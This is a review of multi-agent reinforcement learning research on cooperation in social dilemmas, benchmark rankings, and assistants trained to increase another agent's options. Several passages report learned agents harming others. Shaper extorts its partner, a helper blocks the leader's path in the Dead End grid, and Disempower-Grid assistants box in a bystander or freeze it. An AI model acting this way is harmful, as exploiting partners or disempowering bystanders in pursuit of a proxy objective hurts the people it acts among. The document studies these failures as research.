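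LOLA's tit-for-tat result is weaker support for the script than it may seem, because the researchers built the look-ahead into the learning rule. In its basic form, LOLA also needs access to the partner's parameters and assumes that the partner is an independent learner. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the result as one for tabular policies, which are short lists of probabilities rather than neural networks.

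Attention to a partner's learning does not always produce cooperation either. When Foerster and colleagues paired one LOLA agent with an independent learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two independent learners. Khan and colleagues' agent, Shaper, trains over many episodes against partners that keep learning. In the repeated matrix game, it instead learned to defect while making its partner cooperate. Shaper averaged −0.1 and its partner −2.8, which is worse than the −2.0 of mutual defection.

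### Strategies trained against a library of scripts

Training can also produce cooperation without such look-ahead if the partners already respond to what the learner does. Axelrod later evolved a strategy from a base set of only 12, according to *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues also evolved a strategy, using a library of over 170 opponents.

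Harper and colleagues' most successful learner was a table that lists a move for each of the 64 combinations of the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves and the player's own last two. An evolutionary algorithm scored 40 candidates against the library, kept the best ten, made altered copies of them, and repeated this for 500 generations. Harper and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it doesn't update values step by step as Q-learning does. Other learners were small neural networks or machines with a few internal states.

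In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the top eleven places. The evolved table came first with 2.955 points a round, and the best hand-written strategy, DBS, came twelfth with 2.857. Tit for tat won none of the repetitions. Most of the opponents had also been in the training library, so this was not a test against unseen opponents. But when Knight and colleagues later combined the library with Axelrod's old entries into a field of 272, trained strategies still took eleven of the top sixteen places. The best of Axelrod's entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth.

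The leading trained strategies have only some of Axelrod's five properties. They retaliate quickly, cooperate fully with one another and do not defect first, although the training rewarded only their own scores. But they are complicated, and they exploit weak opponents where they can, which goes against two of the properties. One of the simpler trained strategies cooperates about half the time after it cooperated and its partner defected, but never after it defected and its partner cooperated. Tit for tat always defects in the first case and always cooperates in the second. Axelrod's account would therefore have correctly predicted how good trained strategies treat one another, but not how they treat weak opponents.

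The ranking also changed when Harper and colleagues flipped 5% of moves at random. DBS, a hand-written strategy designed to cope with such errors, came first. Two strategies trained with errors came next, and the evolved table that had won without errors fell out of the top fifteen.

### Varied partners in training

Independent learners defect when they train only with each other, but strategies trained against a varied set of scripts cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of training. Each agent was a neural network that received the full history so far of a 100-round game before each move. It played half its games against another learner and half against a simple script with five randomly drawn probabilities. The agent's input did not label the partner as a learner or a script.

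Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard algorithm and a new one. They ended in mutual defection when the researchers removed the scripts, and also when the researchers kept the scripts but told each agent who its partner was. Perhaps this information lets an agent treat other learners as a separate case, which puts it back in the position of the independent learners.

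Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random scripts, and it learned to work out what sort of partner it had and adapt within a single game. The simplified calculation above suggests why this would be useful. If p and q are each random numbers between 0 and 1 and future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, cooperation is worthwhile with about 22% of partners, so the agent benefits from identifying them.

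The researchers then froze this adaptable agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, pushing its partner into cooperating on unequal terms. When the researchers trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then, as training continued, in their lasting policies. As with LOLA, each agent shapes the other's learning, but here nobody had to write a model of the partner's learning into the rule.

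Weis and colleagues think this offers "a scalable path" to cooperative behaviour. Du and colleagues had already identified exposing agents to sufficiently varied behaviour as a core challenge in preparing them for new partners. Weis and colleagues' claim about scale goes beyond their evidence, because all their experiments use the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is a single move. The experiments do show that neither the payoff matrix nor ordinary learning algorithms make defection by independent learners inevitable. A forecast about learned behaviour in this game therefore has to specify the training partners as well as the payoffs.

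### The Coin Game as a stand-in

Researchers have often used the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed in 2017, to check whether results from the matrix game carry over to a world with movement. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. An agent gains one point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. An agent cooperates by leaving the other's coins alone.

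The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, at least between equally quick agents. Suppose there is one coin of each colour, and each agent gets a coin half the time when both go for it. If both agents are restrained, each scores 1, and if both are greedy, each scores 0. If only one is greedy, it scores 1.5 and the other scores −0.5.

The first learning results also matched the matrix game. Foerster and colleagues found that independent learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to around 60% when the agents had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour. However, *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) cites work in which a successor to LOLA achieved no significant results even in a simplified Coin Game with fully cooperative rewards. Such rewards remove the dilemma, so selfish incentives can't explain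 that failure.

Khan and colleagues raised a more basic objection. In the Coin Game, a memoryless method called the Good Shepherd did about as well as Shaper, which has memory. They had expected the game to require memory, as the matrix game does, where an agent needs to know its partner's last move in order to retaliate. But the positions on the Coin Game's grid often show what has just happened. If both agents and a coin are on one square, for instance, somebody has almost certainly just defected. The second problem is that a practised agent could reach every coin before a beginner did, so the beginner never learned anything, and this looked like successful influence over its learning.

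*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) cites Khan and colleagues' work as evidence that matrix games are hard to turn into grid games. Khan and colleagues make a narrower claim. They dispute only that the Coin Game is a good test of strategies that unfold over time, not that it contains the dilemma. The game is still in use, and *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes it among nine test environments for social dilemmas.

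Khan and colleagues also trained the same methods in a larger grid game, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two agents meet, the tokens they hold determine how likely each is to cooperate. The table gives average rewards per episode, first for the named method and then for its independently learning partner.

| Method | Coin Game | Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix |
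|---|---|---|
| Shaper, with memory | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd, without memory | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Two independent learners | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the Coin Game, memory gave Shaper no advantage over the Good Shepherd, and both methods left the partner worse off than it would have been with another independent learner. In the larger game, Shaper earned clearly more than the Good Shepherd, and with either method the partner earned about four times as much as an independent learner did. A forecast based on the Coin Game would have been wrong about both the value of memory and whether these agents help or harm their partners.

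## The same incentives in larger worlds

The Coin Game and the larger token game may have given such different results because their incentives differ. This is hard to check in a world with movement, which has no explicit payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues proposed a way to estimate one.

### Estimating a payoff matrix from trained agents

The method treats an entire learned policy as though it were one move in a matrix game. Researchers build the resulting empirical payoff matrix in four steps:

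1. They train agents under conditions likely to make some more cooperative than others, such as plentiful and scarce food.
2. They choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold counts as cooperative, and one above the upper threshold counts as defecting.
3. They draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, play every pairing for an episode, and enter the rewards in the corresponding cells.
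4. They repeat this with fresh draws until the averages settle. The four averages are estimates of R, S, T and P.

If the estimates meet the conditions for a social dilemma from at least one starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

The thresholds affect the matrix as well as the labels. Suppose three agents attack in 1%, 10% and 30% of their steps. With thresholds at 5% and 20%, the middle agent belongs to neither group and doesn't affect the matrix. If the researchers lower the upper threshold to 8%, it joins the defectors, and T, S and P all change. A mild attacker may gain so little from a peaceful partner that T falls below R. The matrix would then lack the greed that helps define a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the game was the same. The choice of measure matters in the same way. If researchers counted only attacks, an agent that blocked its rival's path to the food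 would pass as cooperative.

In their experiments, Leibo and colleagues divided policies more coarsely than their definition suggests. They treated policies trained where food was plentiful as cooperators and those trained where it was scarce as defectors. The two groups did differ in aggressiveness, but the researchers labeled each policy by its training environment rather than its behavior.

A two-player matrix has four cells, but a ten-player matrix would have 1,024. For larger groups, Guo and colleagues use Schelling diagrams, which plot the average reward for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. Fear is present if defecting brings a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed is present if it does when many others cooperate. Researchers still have to decide beforehand which policies count as cooperative.

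### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied their method to two grid games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and an eaten apple grows back after a set number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a set period. An agent defects by firing often. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

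Each agent learned independently with a small deep Q-network. The researchers trained pairs for 40 million steps in worlds that differed in how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce and absences were long, and less so where apples were plentiful and absences were short. When aggression changed during training, it almost always increased.

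In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger, and also when the reward reached wolves further away. Some pairs learned to meet first and then hunt together, while in others one wolf learned to find the prey and wait for its partner. A designer scripting a cooperative wolf might easily have thought of only one of these strategies.

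In Gathering, most settings that produced a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. An aggressive agent gains by removing a peaceful rival (greed), and a peaceful agent risks being removed (fear). Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples and does better than it would as the only peaceful agent. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, but other settings produced Chicken and Stag Hunt. Someone who saw only the payoff matrices could therefore mistake one version of Gathering and one version of Wolfpack for the same game.

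### When the same change has opposite effects

The researchers next changed the agents and left the games alone.

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| They give future rewards more weight | More | More |
| They learn from a larger store of past experience | Less | Less |
| They have a larger neural network | More | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, defection is harder, because an aggressive agent has to aim at a moving target, while a peaceful one can largely ignore its rival and walk to the apples. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder, because cooperating wolves have to keep track of each other as well as the prey, while a lone hunter can ignore its partner. In both games, a larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn. Changing the numbers in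 a payoff matrix can't express this difference in difficulty, because players in a matrix game can already carry out either choice.

The explanation fits both results, but Leibo and colleagues offered it after seeing them. A more demanding test would be to make the beam aim automatically. If the explanation is right, this should remove most of the effect of network size in Gathering.

The other two effects went in the same direction in both games, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. More experience reduced defection in Gathering because agents got better at dodging the beam, and in Wolfpack because they got better at hunting together. In a third game, experience might improve some skill that makes defection easier. Patient agents defected more, whereas the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that patience helps cooperation, because tit for tat is stable only if players care enough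 about future rounds. But these agents act only on what they currently see, so they can hardly base their behaviour on a partner's record as tit for tat does. In Gathering, tagging a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later, so patient agents have more reason to do it, though even they did not learn to defect where apples were very abundant.

### A stag hunt on a five-by-five grid

Yasir and colleagues kept a game's payoffs fixed and varied the world in which it was played. Two agents, a stag and two plants occupy a grid of 25 cells. An agent that steps onto a plant earns 2 points. If both agents are on the stag's cell, each earns 25, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses 1. An agent stops moving once it has received any of these rewards, and the episode ends when both have stopped. This makes the game resemble a single choice between hunting and foraging.

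The researchers made three features either predictable or random: where the agents start, where the stag starts, and how the stag moves. When its movement is predictable, the stag walks towards the nearest agent. They trained five pairs of independent learners in each of the eight resulting variants, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that changes a policy in small steps.

| Variant | Agents start | Stag starts | Stag moves | Pairs learned |
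|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | In fixed corners | In the centre | Towards an agent | Hunting and some foraging |
| RFF | At random | In the centre | Towards an agent | Hunting and some foraging |
| FRF | In fixed corners | At random | Towards an agent | Hunting and some foraging |
| RRF | At random | At random | Towards an agent | Hunting and some foraging |
| FRR | In fixed corners | At random | At random | Hunting and some foraging |
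| FFR | In fixed corners | In the centre | At random | Foraging |
| RFR | At random | In the centre | At random | Foraging |
| RRR | At random | At random | At random | Foraging |

In the last three variants, the two agents' combined reward rarely exceeded 4, although successful hunters would have earned 50.

Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging to increased complexity, by which they mean more randomness. But the number of random features does not explain the pattern, since agents learned to hunt in FRR, which has two, and to forage in FFR, which has only one. The stag's movement is a better predictor. The stag moved at random in every variant that ended in foraging, though it also did so in FRR. With only five runs of each variant, that exception is weak evidence.

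The payoff matrix gives no warning of the foraging. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 25p − (1 − p) on average and foraging earns 2. Hunting is better when

26p − 1 > 2, or p > 3/26

which is about 0.12. An agent should therefore hunt even if it thinks its partner will probably forage. The usual test of which choice is less risky, known as risk dominance, supposes that the partner is equally likely to do either. Against such a partner, hunting earns 12 points on average and foraging earns 2. Hunting is thus better on this test as well as having the best joint outcome.

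Yasir and colleagues nevertheless call mutual foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it minimises the risk from a partner who does not cooperate. They are comparing worst cases, in which a forager still gets 2 points and a hunter loses 1. A forecaster who applied the standard definition of risk dominance to the matrix would have predicted hunting.

The matrix the designers wrote down may differ from the one the agents faced. Yasir and colleagues estimated the matrix the agents faced in each of the three foraging variants, using the method of Leibo and colleagues. The table below shows the first player's payoffs, and the last column is derived from them.

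| Matrix | R | S | T | P | Hunting pays if the partner hunts with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 25 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| FFR | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| RFR | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| RRR | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 |

The estimated matrices are still Stag Hunts and still favour hunting, so the incentives carried over to the grid, but the learners still ended up foraging. A "hunting" policy here is one that Yasir and colleagues specially trained to hunt. To average 8.38 in RRR, a pair of these policies must have caught the stag in at least 28% of episodes, but not in all of them.

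Two further experiments suggest why. In one, a single controller moved both agents and tried to maximise their combined reward. It had no partner to distrust and no reason to prefer 4 points to 50, yet it did badly in the same three variants. In the other, the researchers first trained agents in a version where plants were worth nothing and agents lost half a point at every step. When the researchers restored the original rewards, the agents earned far more than they could have by foraging. So the agents could hunt in these worlds, and hunting remained worthwhile once they had learned how. Without this preparation, agents did no better even after the researchers searched for better training settings and then trained them for 12,000 rounds instead of 1,000.

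This suggests that agents have trouble discovering the joint hunt, and a rough calculation shows why they might. In the matrix, two agents who choose to hunt always succeed, but in the grid they have to reach the stag's cell together. If an untrained partner is equally likely to be on any of the 25 cells, an agent that steps onto the stag will find its partner there 4% of the time. The step then earns 0.04 × 25 − 0.96, or 0.04 points on average, while a plant earns 2. Early in training, the agent therefore does better by foraging for plants, and the more it forages, the less its partner can learn about hunting. A stag that walks towards the agents makes the joint hunt easier, since two agents waiting on the same cell will eventually meet it there. As in Gathering and Wolfpack, the matrix shows the value of cooperation for agents that already know how to cooperate.

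### Supply and demand among learned traders

Simple theory sometimes predicts the direction of learned behaviour. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested textbook economics in a grid world with fruit trees. Half the agents were apple farmers, who could harvest a ripe apple tree at once but had only a 5% chance per step of harvesting bananas. They earned 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for a banana. Harvest rates and rewards were reversed for banana farmers. An agent could offer up to three of one fruit for up to three of the other, and the environment made the exchange whenever two nearby agents had compatible offers.

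Economic theory predicts that apples will become cheaper if apple trees become more common. Agents settled on trading three apples for three bananas where apple and banana trees were equally common, and three apples for two bananas where apple trees were twice as common. The rewards did not determine these prices, because both kinds of farmer would have done better trading at any available price than eating the fruit they grew most easily.

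The prediction held over a wide range. Johanson and colleagues trained separate populations with apple tree densities from a fifth of the usual level to five times that level. Apples were cheaper where they were more plentiful, and adding banana trees raised the price of apples. The highest apple prices also led farmers to produce slightly more apples, as theory predicts.

Economic theory predicted the results less well when the researchers changed the agents' reward for eating fruit. A larger reward for eating apples should increase demand, which should raise both the price and production. When all agents got the larger reward, the price rose but production hardly changed. When only banana farmers got it, neither changed, although the researchers had expected these farmers to outbid one another. Reducing the banana farmers' reward to a half or a third lowered the price without affecting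 production. Johanson and colleagues call their supply and demand results "a partial success".

The researchers suspected that production responded so little to price because farmers lost only a quarter of a point per step, so they already picked most of what they could whatever the price. When the researchers raised this penalty to a full point and added a marketplace that always traded at a fixed price, production rose smoothly with the price. With the higher penalty but no marketplace, trade largely disappeared. Agents then lost points walking around in search of partners who were themselves still learning to trade.

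Trade also depended on a hunger penalty. By default, agents that went 30 steps without eating lost a point per step until they ate. Trained agents almost never incurred this penalty, yet when the researchers removed it, trade did not develop and total reward fell. This is probably because hunger gives untrained agents a reason to grow the fruit they can harvest easily and to carry some of it around. Without hunger, apple farmers spent most of their time harvesting bananas inefficiently and ate whatever they picked, so they had little fruit left with which to discover trading. A forecaster relying on the textbook account of supply and demand would have no reason to expect trade to depend on this penalty.

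The learning algorithm also mattered. Johanson and colleagues' agents learned to trade consistently when trained with V-MPO. With the older A2C, only eight of sixteen agents ever did better than an agent that stood still and starved, and the population did not learn to trade. In earlier, simpler versions of the world, A2C agents sometimes traded, but always one fruit for one fruit, whatever the supply.

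The designers made several compromises so that their agents would learn to trade at all. Their study is therefore good evidence that supply and demand can predict the direction of prices once agents trade, but much weaker evidence about whether agents in another world would start trading. The economic model assumes that people already know how to trade, just as a payoff matrix assumes that players already know how to hunt.

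### Larger grids and larger teams

If the difficulty lies in discovering how to cooperate, a larger world should sometimes prevent cooperation even when the agents' interests coincide. Khan and Gini tested this in *Learning to Cooperate using Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent System*. Two agents had to lift a load and carry it together, and they dropped it if they stepped in different directions. Each agent knew where it, the load and the goal were, but not where its partner was.

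| Grid | Possible positions of the two agents | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 | 144 | 100,000 rounds | Learned |
| 5 × 5 | 625 | 200,000 rounds | Learned |
| 8 × 6 | 2,304 | 1,000,000 rounds | Not learned |

When the agents could tell each other their positions, they learned the task on the largest grid too, so the failure depended on what the agents knew as well as on the size of the grid. These experiments were small and informal, and Khan and Gini say that more would be needed to settle the matter. Still, the experiments show that success on two small grids may not predict success on a third that is only about twice as large.

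A small increase in size can also affect some learning methods much more than others. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven algorithms on tasks where all agents share the same reward. In some of these tasks, agents forage for food that they can often collect only by working together. Two of the foraging tasks have labels that differ only in grid size. The average score of the QMIX algorithm fell from 0.94 on the 8 × 8 grid to 0.00 on the 9 × 9 grid, while QPLEX, a related algorithm, scored 0.63 and 0.60. QPLEX's results varied so much between its five runs that its averages are only a rough guide.

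### Whether the best algorithm stays the best

Papadopoulos and colleagues' results also show whether a ranking of training methods holds in a larger world, because one of their tasks, Spread, comes in three sizes. In Spread, a team has to cover as many landmarks as it has members without colliding. We can use the reported scores to calculate the rank correlation between two sizes, which measures how similar the order of the training methods is in each.

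| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Four agents and five agents | 0.88 |
| Four agents and eight agents | −0.05 |

Adding one agent left the ranking of the algorithms almost unchanged, but when the team doubled from four agents to eight, the correlation between the two rankings was only −0.05. QPLEX fell from first to last, but excluding it raises the correlation only to 0.26. With just eleven algorithms, the 95% interval around −0.05 runs from roughly −0.63 to 0.57, so a moderately useful relation could still exist, but these data don't justify relying on one.

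Changing an environment's layout can matter as much as changing its size. Three of the tasks come from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In a small open kitchen, the algorithms MAA2C and MAPPO scored about the same, 287 and 280. In a kitchen that gives each cook a separate area, MAA2C scored 488 and MAPPO 0.3. In a third kitchen, built around a ring, no algorithm scored above 0.13. The cooks share every reward, so selfishness cannot explain these failures.

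Switching to a different benchmark produced further reversals. EOI, EMC and MASER, three algorithms that encourage agents to explore, had achieved leading results in games where a team fights or plays football against programmed opponents, but they did considerably worse than standard methods in most of the purely cooperative tasks. A few algorithms, including MAPPO, were fairly consistent across benchmarks, so the rankings were not arbitrary. But MAPPO had led an earlier comparison on tasks with warehouse robots, and three other algorithms overtook it in the harder versions of those tasks that Papadopoulos and colleagues used. Their results also contradict the earlier study's conclusion that methods such as QMIX and QPLEX need frequent rewards to learn.

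Most of these comparisons use about five training runs per setting, largely because training several agents at once takes a lot of computation. Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax trains agents at least 50 times faster than comparable software for an earlier suite of social dilemmas, which should make larger samples practical. SocialJax doesn't include Gathering or Wolfpack, so repeating the network-size experiment in it would require rebuilding both games first.

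## Agents trained to help others

The hunters, traders and cooks in those larger worlds all worked for their own rewards, and when they helped each other, they did so because helping increased those rewards. A designer can also reward an agent for helping itself, but then needs a definition of help that the program can compute at every step. Defining help as the other party getting what it wants works only if the helper knows what that is.

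One answer is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant are both scored by the person's goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that such inferences are often wrong, and that pursuing even a slightly wrong goal can do harm. They study an alternative in which the assistant ignores the person's goal and tries to increase what the person is able to do. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the helper this way in the hand-crafted door grid, then applied the same definition of help in two larger, more complex games.

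### Counting another agent's options

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's choice in three ways. Discrete choice is a count:

DCₙ(s) = the number of different states that the leader can reach from s within n steps

Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each of those states is. If p(s′) is the probability that the leader will be in state s′ after n steps, then

ECₙ(s) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

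This is the entropy of the leader's future position, in bits. It is high when the leader could end up in many places with similar probability. It is at most the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it is a lower bound on discrete choice measured on the same scale.

Immediate choice looks only one step ahead, and replaces the leader's next position with its next move:

IC(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

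Here π(a|s) is the probability that the leader takes action a in state s. If each action leads to a different place, immediate choice is the same as entropic choice with n = 1.

An eleven-cell grid is enough to show how these measures behave. Dots mark free cells, and A marks a free cell with an apple.

```
. . .
. . . . A
. . .
```

From the centre of the room, the leader can stay put or move in four directions, so its one-step discrete choice is 5. From the apple cell, at the end of the passage, it can only stay or step back, so its discrete choice is 2. If the leader moves at random, its five possible next positions from the centre are equally likely, and its entropic choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In the apple cell, three of its five actions run into a wall and a fourth is to stay, so it remains there with probability 0.8 and its entropic choice is 0.72 bits. Immediate choice is 2.32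 bits in both places, because the formula counts a move into a wall as a separate option. This shortcut is therefore safest where there are few walls.

Immediate choice can also be low when nothing restricts the leader. A leader that walks straight towards an apple, taking the best step with probability 0.96 and each of the other four actions with probability 0.01, has an immediate choice of 0.32 bits, even in the middle of an empty room. The measure makes sense only if we assume that the leader picks better actions more often. Then a spread of probabilities means that several moves are about equally good, since a leader with one good move left will nearly always take it. But several moves can also be equally likely because they are equally useless, and the formula gives the same value in both cases.

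Empowerment, the older measure, asks how much influence an agent's actions have on its future. Yang and colleagues give the standard definition, in which A is a sequence of actions and S is the state that follows it:

E(s) = max I(A; S | s), with I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

H is entropy, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the future once we know what the agent did. In a deterministic grid with no other moving agents, that term is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states and ranks situations the same way discrete choice does. Empowerment differs from entropic choice when the agent is not in control. Someone on a raft that drifts at random has high entropic choice, because the raft could end up in many places, but zero empowerment, because their actions don't affect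 where it goes.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation in large worlds, so in 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed a substitute that takes less, in a method called Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). AvE simulates many random walks by the person and takes the variance of their endpoints. This rewards reaching distant places more than reaching many different ones. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a corridor ten cells long, with equal probability, gets a variance of 20.25, while someone who can reach all nine cells of a small room gets 1.33.

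### The door and the dead end

In the grids described at the start, a helper could let the leader through a door by standing on a switch (Door), or keep the leader from its apple by standing at the mouth of a passage (Dead End). Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the helper by Q-learning, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7.

With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper stood on the switch in Door and moved to a distant cell in Dead End, where it stayed out of the way. With a short horizon and the low discount factor, it did not coordinate with the leader in Door, and the leader never got its apple. Discounting probably explains much of this difference. If the switch is five steps away, a discount factor of 0.7 multiplies the benefit of reaching it by 0.17, and a discount factor of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.00001.

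In Dead End, a helper with a short horizon and the higher discount factor walked to the entrance of the passage and stood in it, which was worse than doing nothing. Discrete and entropic choice gave the same outcomes, so the failure was not specific to one formula.

AvE did no better. The table shows what its helper did at each horizon.

| Horizon | Door | Dead End |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left it shut | Kept clear |
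| 3 | Opened it | Blocked the passage |
| 12 | Left it shut | Blocked the passage |

No single horizon worked in both grids. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the variance of an agent's position is not always a good measure of its empowerment, as the corridor example above would suggest.

### Why a helper would block the way

The helper's reward encourages this blocking. It is higher when the leader has more options, and a dead end offers few, so the helper has a reason to keep the leader out, whether or not the leader's apple is inside.

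The eleven-cell grid shows how the horizon matters. Suppose the leader always heads for the apple and stays there. If the helper keeps out of the way (for simplicity, outside the grid), the leader ends up in the apple cell. If the helper stands in the first cell of the passage, the leader ends up in the room, next to the helper. The table gives the leader's discrete choice in each final position.

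| Horizon | Helper blocks | Helper keeps clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 |

With a horizon of one step, the helper doubles its reward by blocking the passage. With a horizon of five steps, the leader could get from the apple to any cell in the grid, so the passage no longer counts as a trap, and blocking it would only put two cells out of the leader's reach.

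Franzmeyer and colleagues say that a large enough horizon and discount factor prevent the failure. This is true in their grid, but what counts as large enough depends on the size of the world. Suppose the same two-cell passage opens onto a hall that extends at least twelve cells in every direction from the entrance. With a horizon of twelve steps, a leader stuck at the entrance can reach 13² = 169 cells. A leader beside the apple needs two steps to get back to the hall, so it can reach 11² = 121 cells there, plus the two in the passage, or 123. The helper should therefore block the passage again. By this reasoning, the horizon has to be long enough to cover most of the hall, and a setting tuned in a small grid would fail in a bigger one with the same layout.

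That calculation leaves out discounting and assumes a very stubborn leader, so it is a prediction that still needs testing. Franzmeyer and colleagues could identify the successful setting because they knew which behaviour they wanted in each grid. Someone choosing a horizon for a warehouse, where nobody has worked out the right behaviour beforehand, can't check the choice this way.

### Foraging and Tag

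The first of the larger games was level-based foraging, in which two agents move around a grid and can collect an apple only when both stand beside it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a pair of agents that shared the reward, then froze one of them and made it the leader. They then trained a new helper from scratch beside it. The helper was rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice, not for collecting apples.

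The other game was Tag, in which agents move freely through an open area instead of from cell to cell. Adversaries gain reward when they catch the leader, and the leader loses reward. The researchers first trained the adversaries and the leader without helpers. They then added helpers, which had to protect the leader instead of opening something but were again rewarded for the leader's immediate choice, and counted how often the adversaries caught the leader.

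In both games, Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helpers with agents trained on the leader's own reward. This is a demanding baseline because the choice-trained helpers did not receive that reward. Across their environments, the choice-trained helpers performed about as well as the agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. One possible reason is that choice changes at every step, while catches and shared apples are rare, so an agent learns from them slowly.

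In foraging, the researchers calculated the leader's immediate choice directly from its policy, instead of having the helper estimate it from the leader's actions. This is sensible in an experiment because it tests whether choice is a good objective separately from whether a helper can measure it. But the result then applies to a helper that can read the leader's probabilities, an advantage that would be hard to give an assistant outside a simulation.

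### Whether the failure in the grid was a false alarm

The helpers were useful in both foraging and Tag, although we would have expected trouble based on Dead End. There, the helper blocked the passage when a short horizon was combined with a high discount factor. The larger games used the same combination, since immediate choice is entropic choice with a horizon of one and the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.95.

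The prediction from the grid was therefore wrong for these two games, but the failure seen in the grid may not be peculiar to it. The argument about blocking applies only where the leader wants to be somewhere with few options, such as the end of a passage with an apple in it. Tag has no such place. A fugitive has few good moves when pursuers are closing in and many when it is safe, so more choice and more safety nearly always go together. The link between choice and what the leader wants is looser in foraging, where a leader heading for an apple has low immediate choice. But the leader in that game cannot collect anything unless the helper comes too, and a helper that kept away, or kept the leader away, would have given up whatever choice the leader gained from having a partner nearby.

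The designers chose the larger games as well as the small ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe their environments as ones in which the other agent's success depends on altruistic behaviour. The exception was Dead End, where the leader only needed the helper not to interfere. It was also where the helper did harm. The larger games tested whether a choice-trained agent could help a leader that needed it, but hardly tested whether the agent would avoid interfering when its help was not needed.

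For now, the failure in Dead End is best read as a prediction that a short-sighted helper will obstruct an agent whose goal is in a confined place. Success in two games without such places does not refute that prediction. The natural next experiment would be to put an apple at the end of a passage in the foraging game and see whether a one-step helper stands in the entrance.

### A second person in the grid

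Yang and colleagues changed a different condition, which other agents are present. They note that earlier work on assistance without goal inference mostly assumed one assistant and one simulated person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a 2024 paper by Myers and colleagues that developed another way of approximating empowerment, is one of their examples. When other agents were present in earlier work, they were adversaries, as in Tag. Homes and hospitals also contain people who are neither users nor adversaries, such as the patients and other staff on a ward where a robot assists a nurse.

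Their suite of grids, Disempower-Grid, therefore has three agents: an assistant, a user it is meant to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander are both simulated. Each earns its own reward for reaching a star, which in some grids requires touching a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so they don't have to compete for it. They cannot walk through each other or move boxes. The assistant doesn't know their goals, and its reward depends only on the user's options.

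The researchers tried four versions of that reward: empowerment, the AvE variance, discrete choice and entropic choice. For each, they estimated the user's options by simulating a user that moves at random, which they consider a worst-case assumption for an assistant that doesn't know how the user behaves. They then trained assistants in four example grids, with five training runs for each.

| Grid | What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
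|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk about, and push or pull boxes next to it | The assistant pushed a box into place so that it blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway |
| Push Adjacent | Walk about and push boxes, but not pull them | It lost about as much empowerment, although the user gained less |
| Move Any | Move any box without having a body of its own | It lost empowerment |
| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant froze it, and did so more often as training went on |

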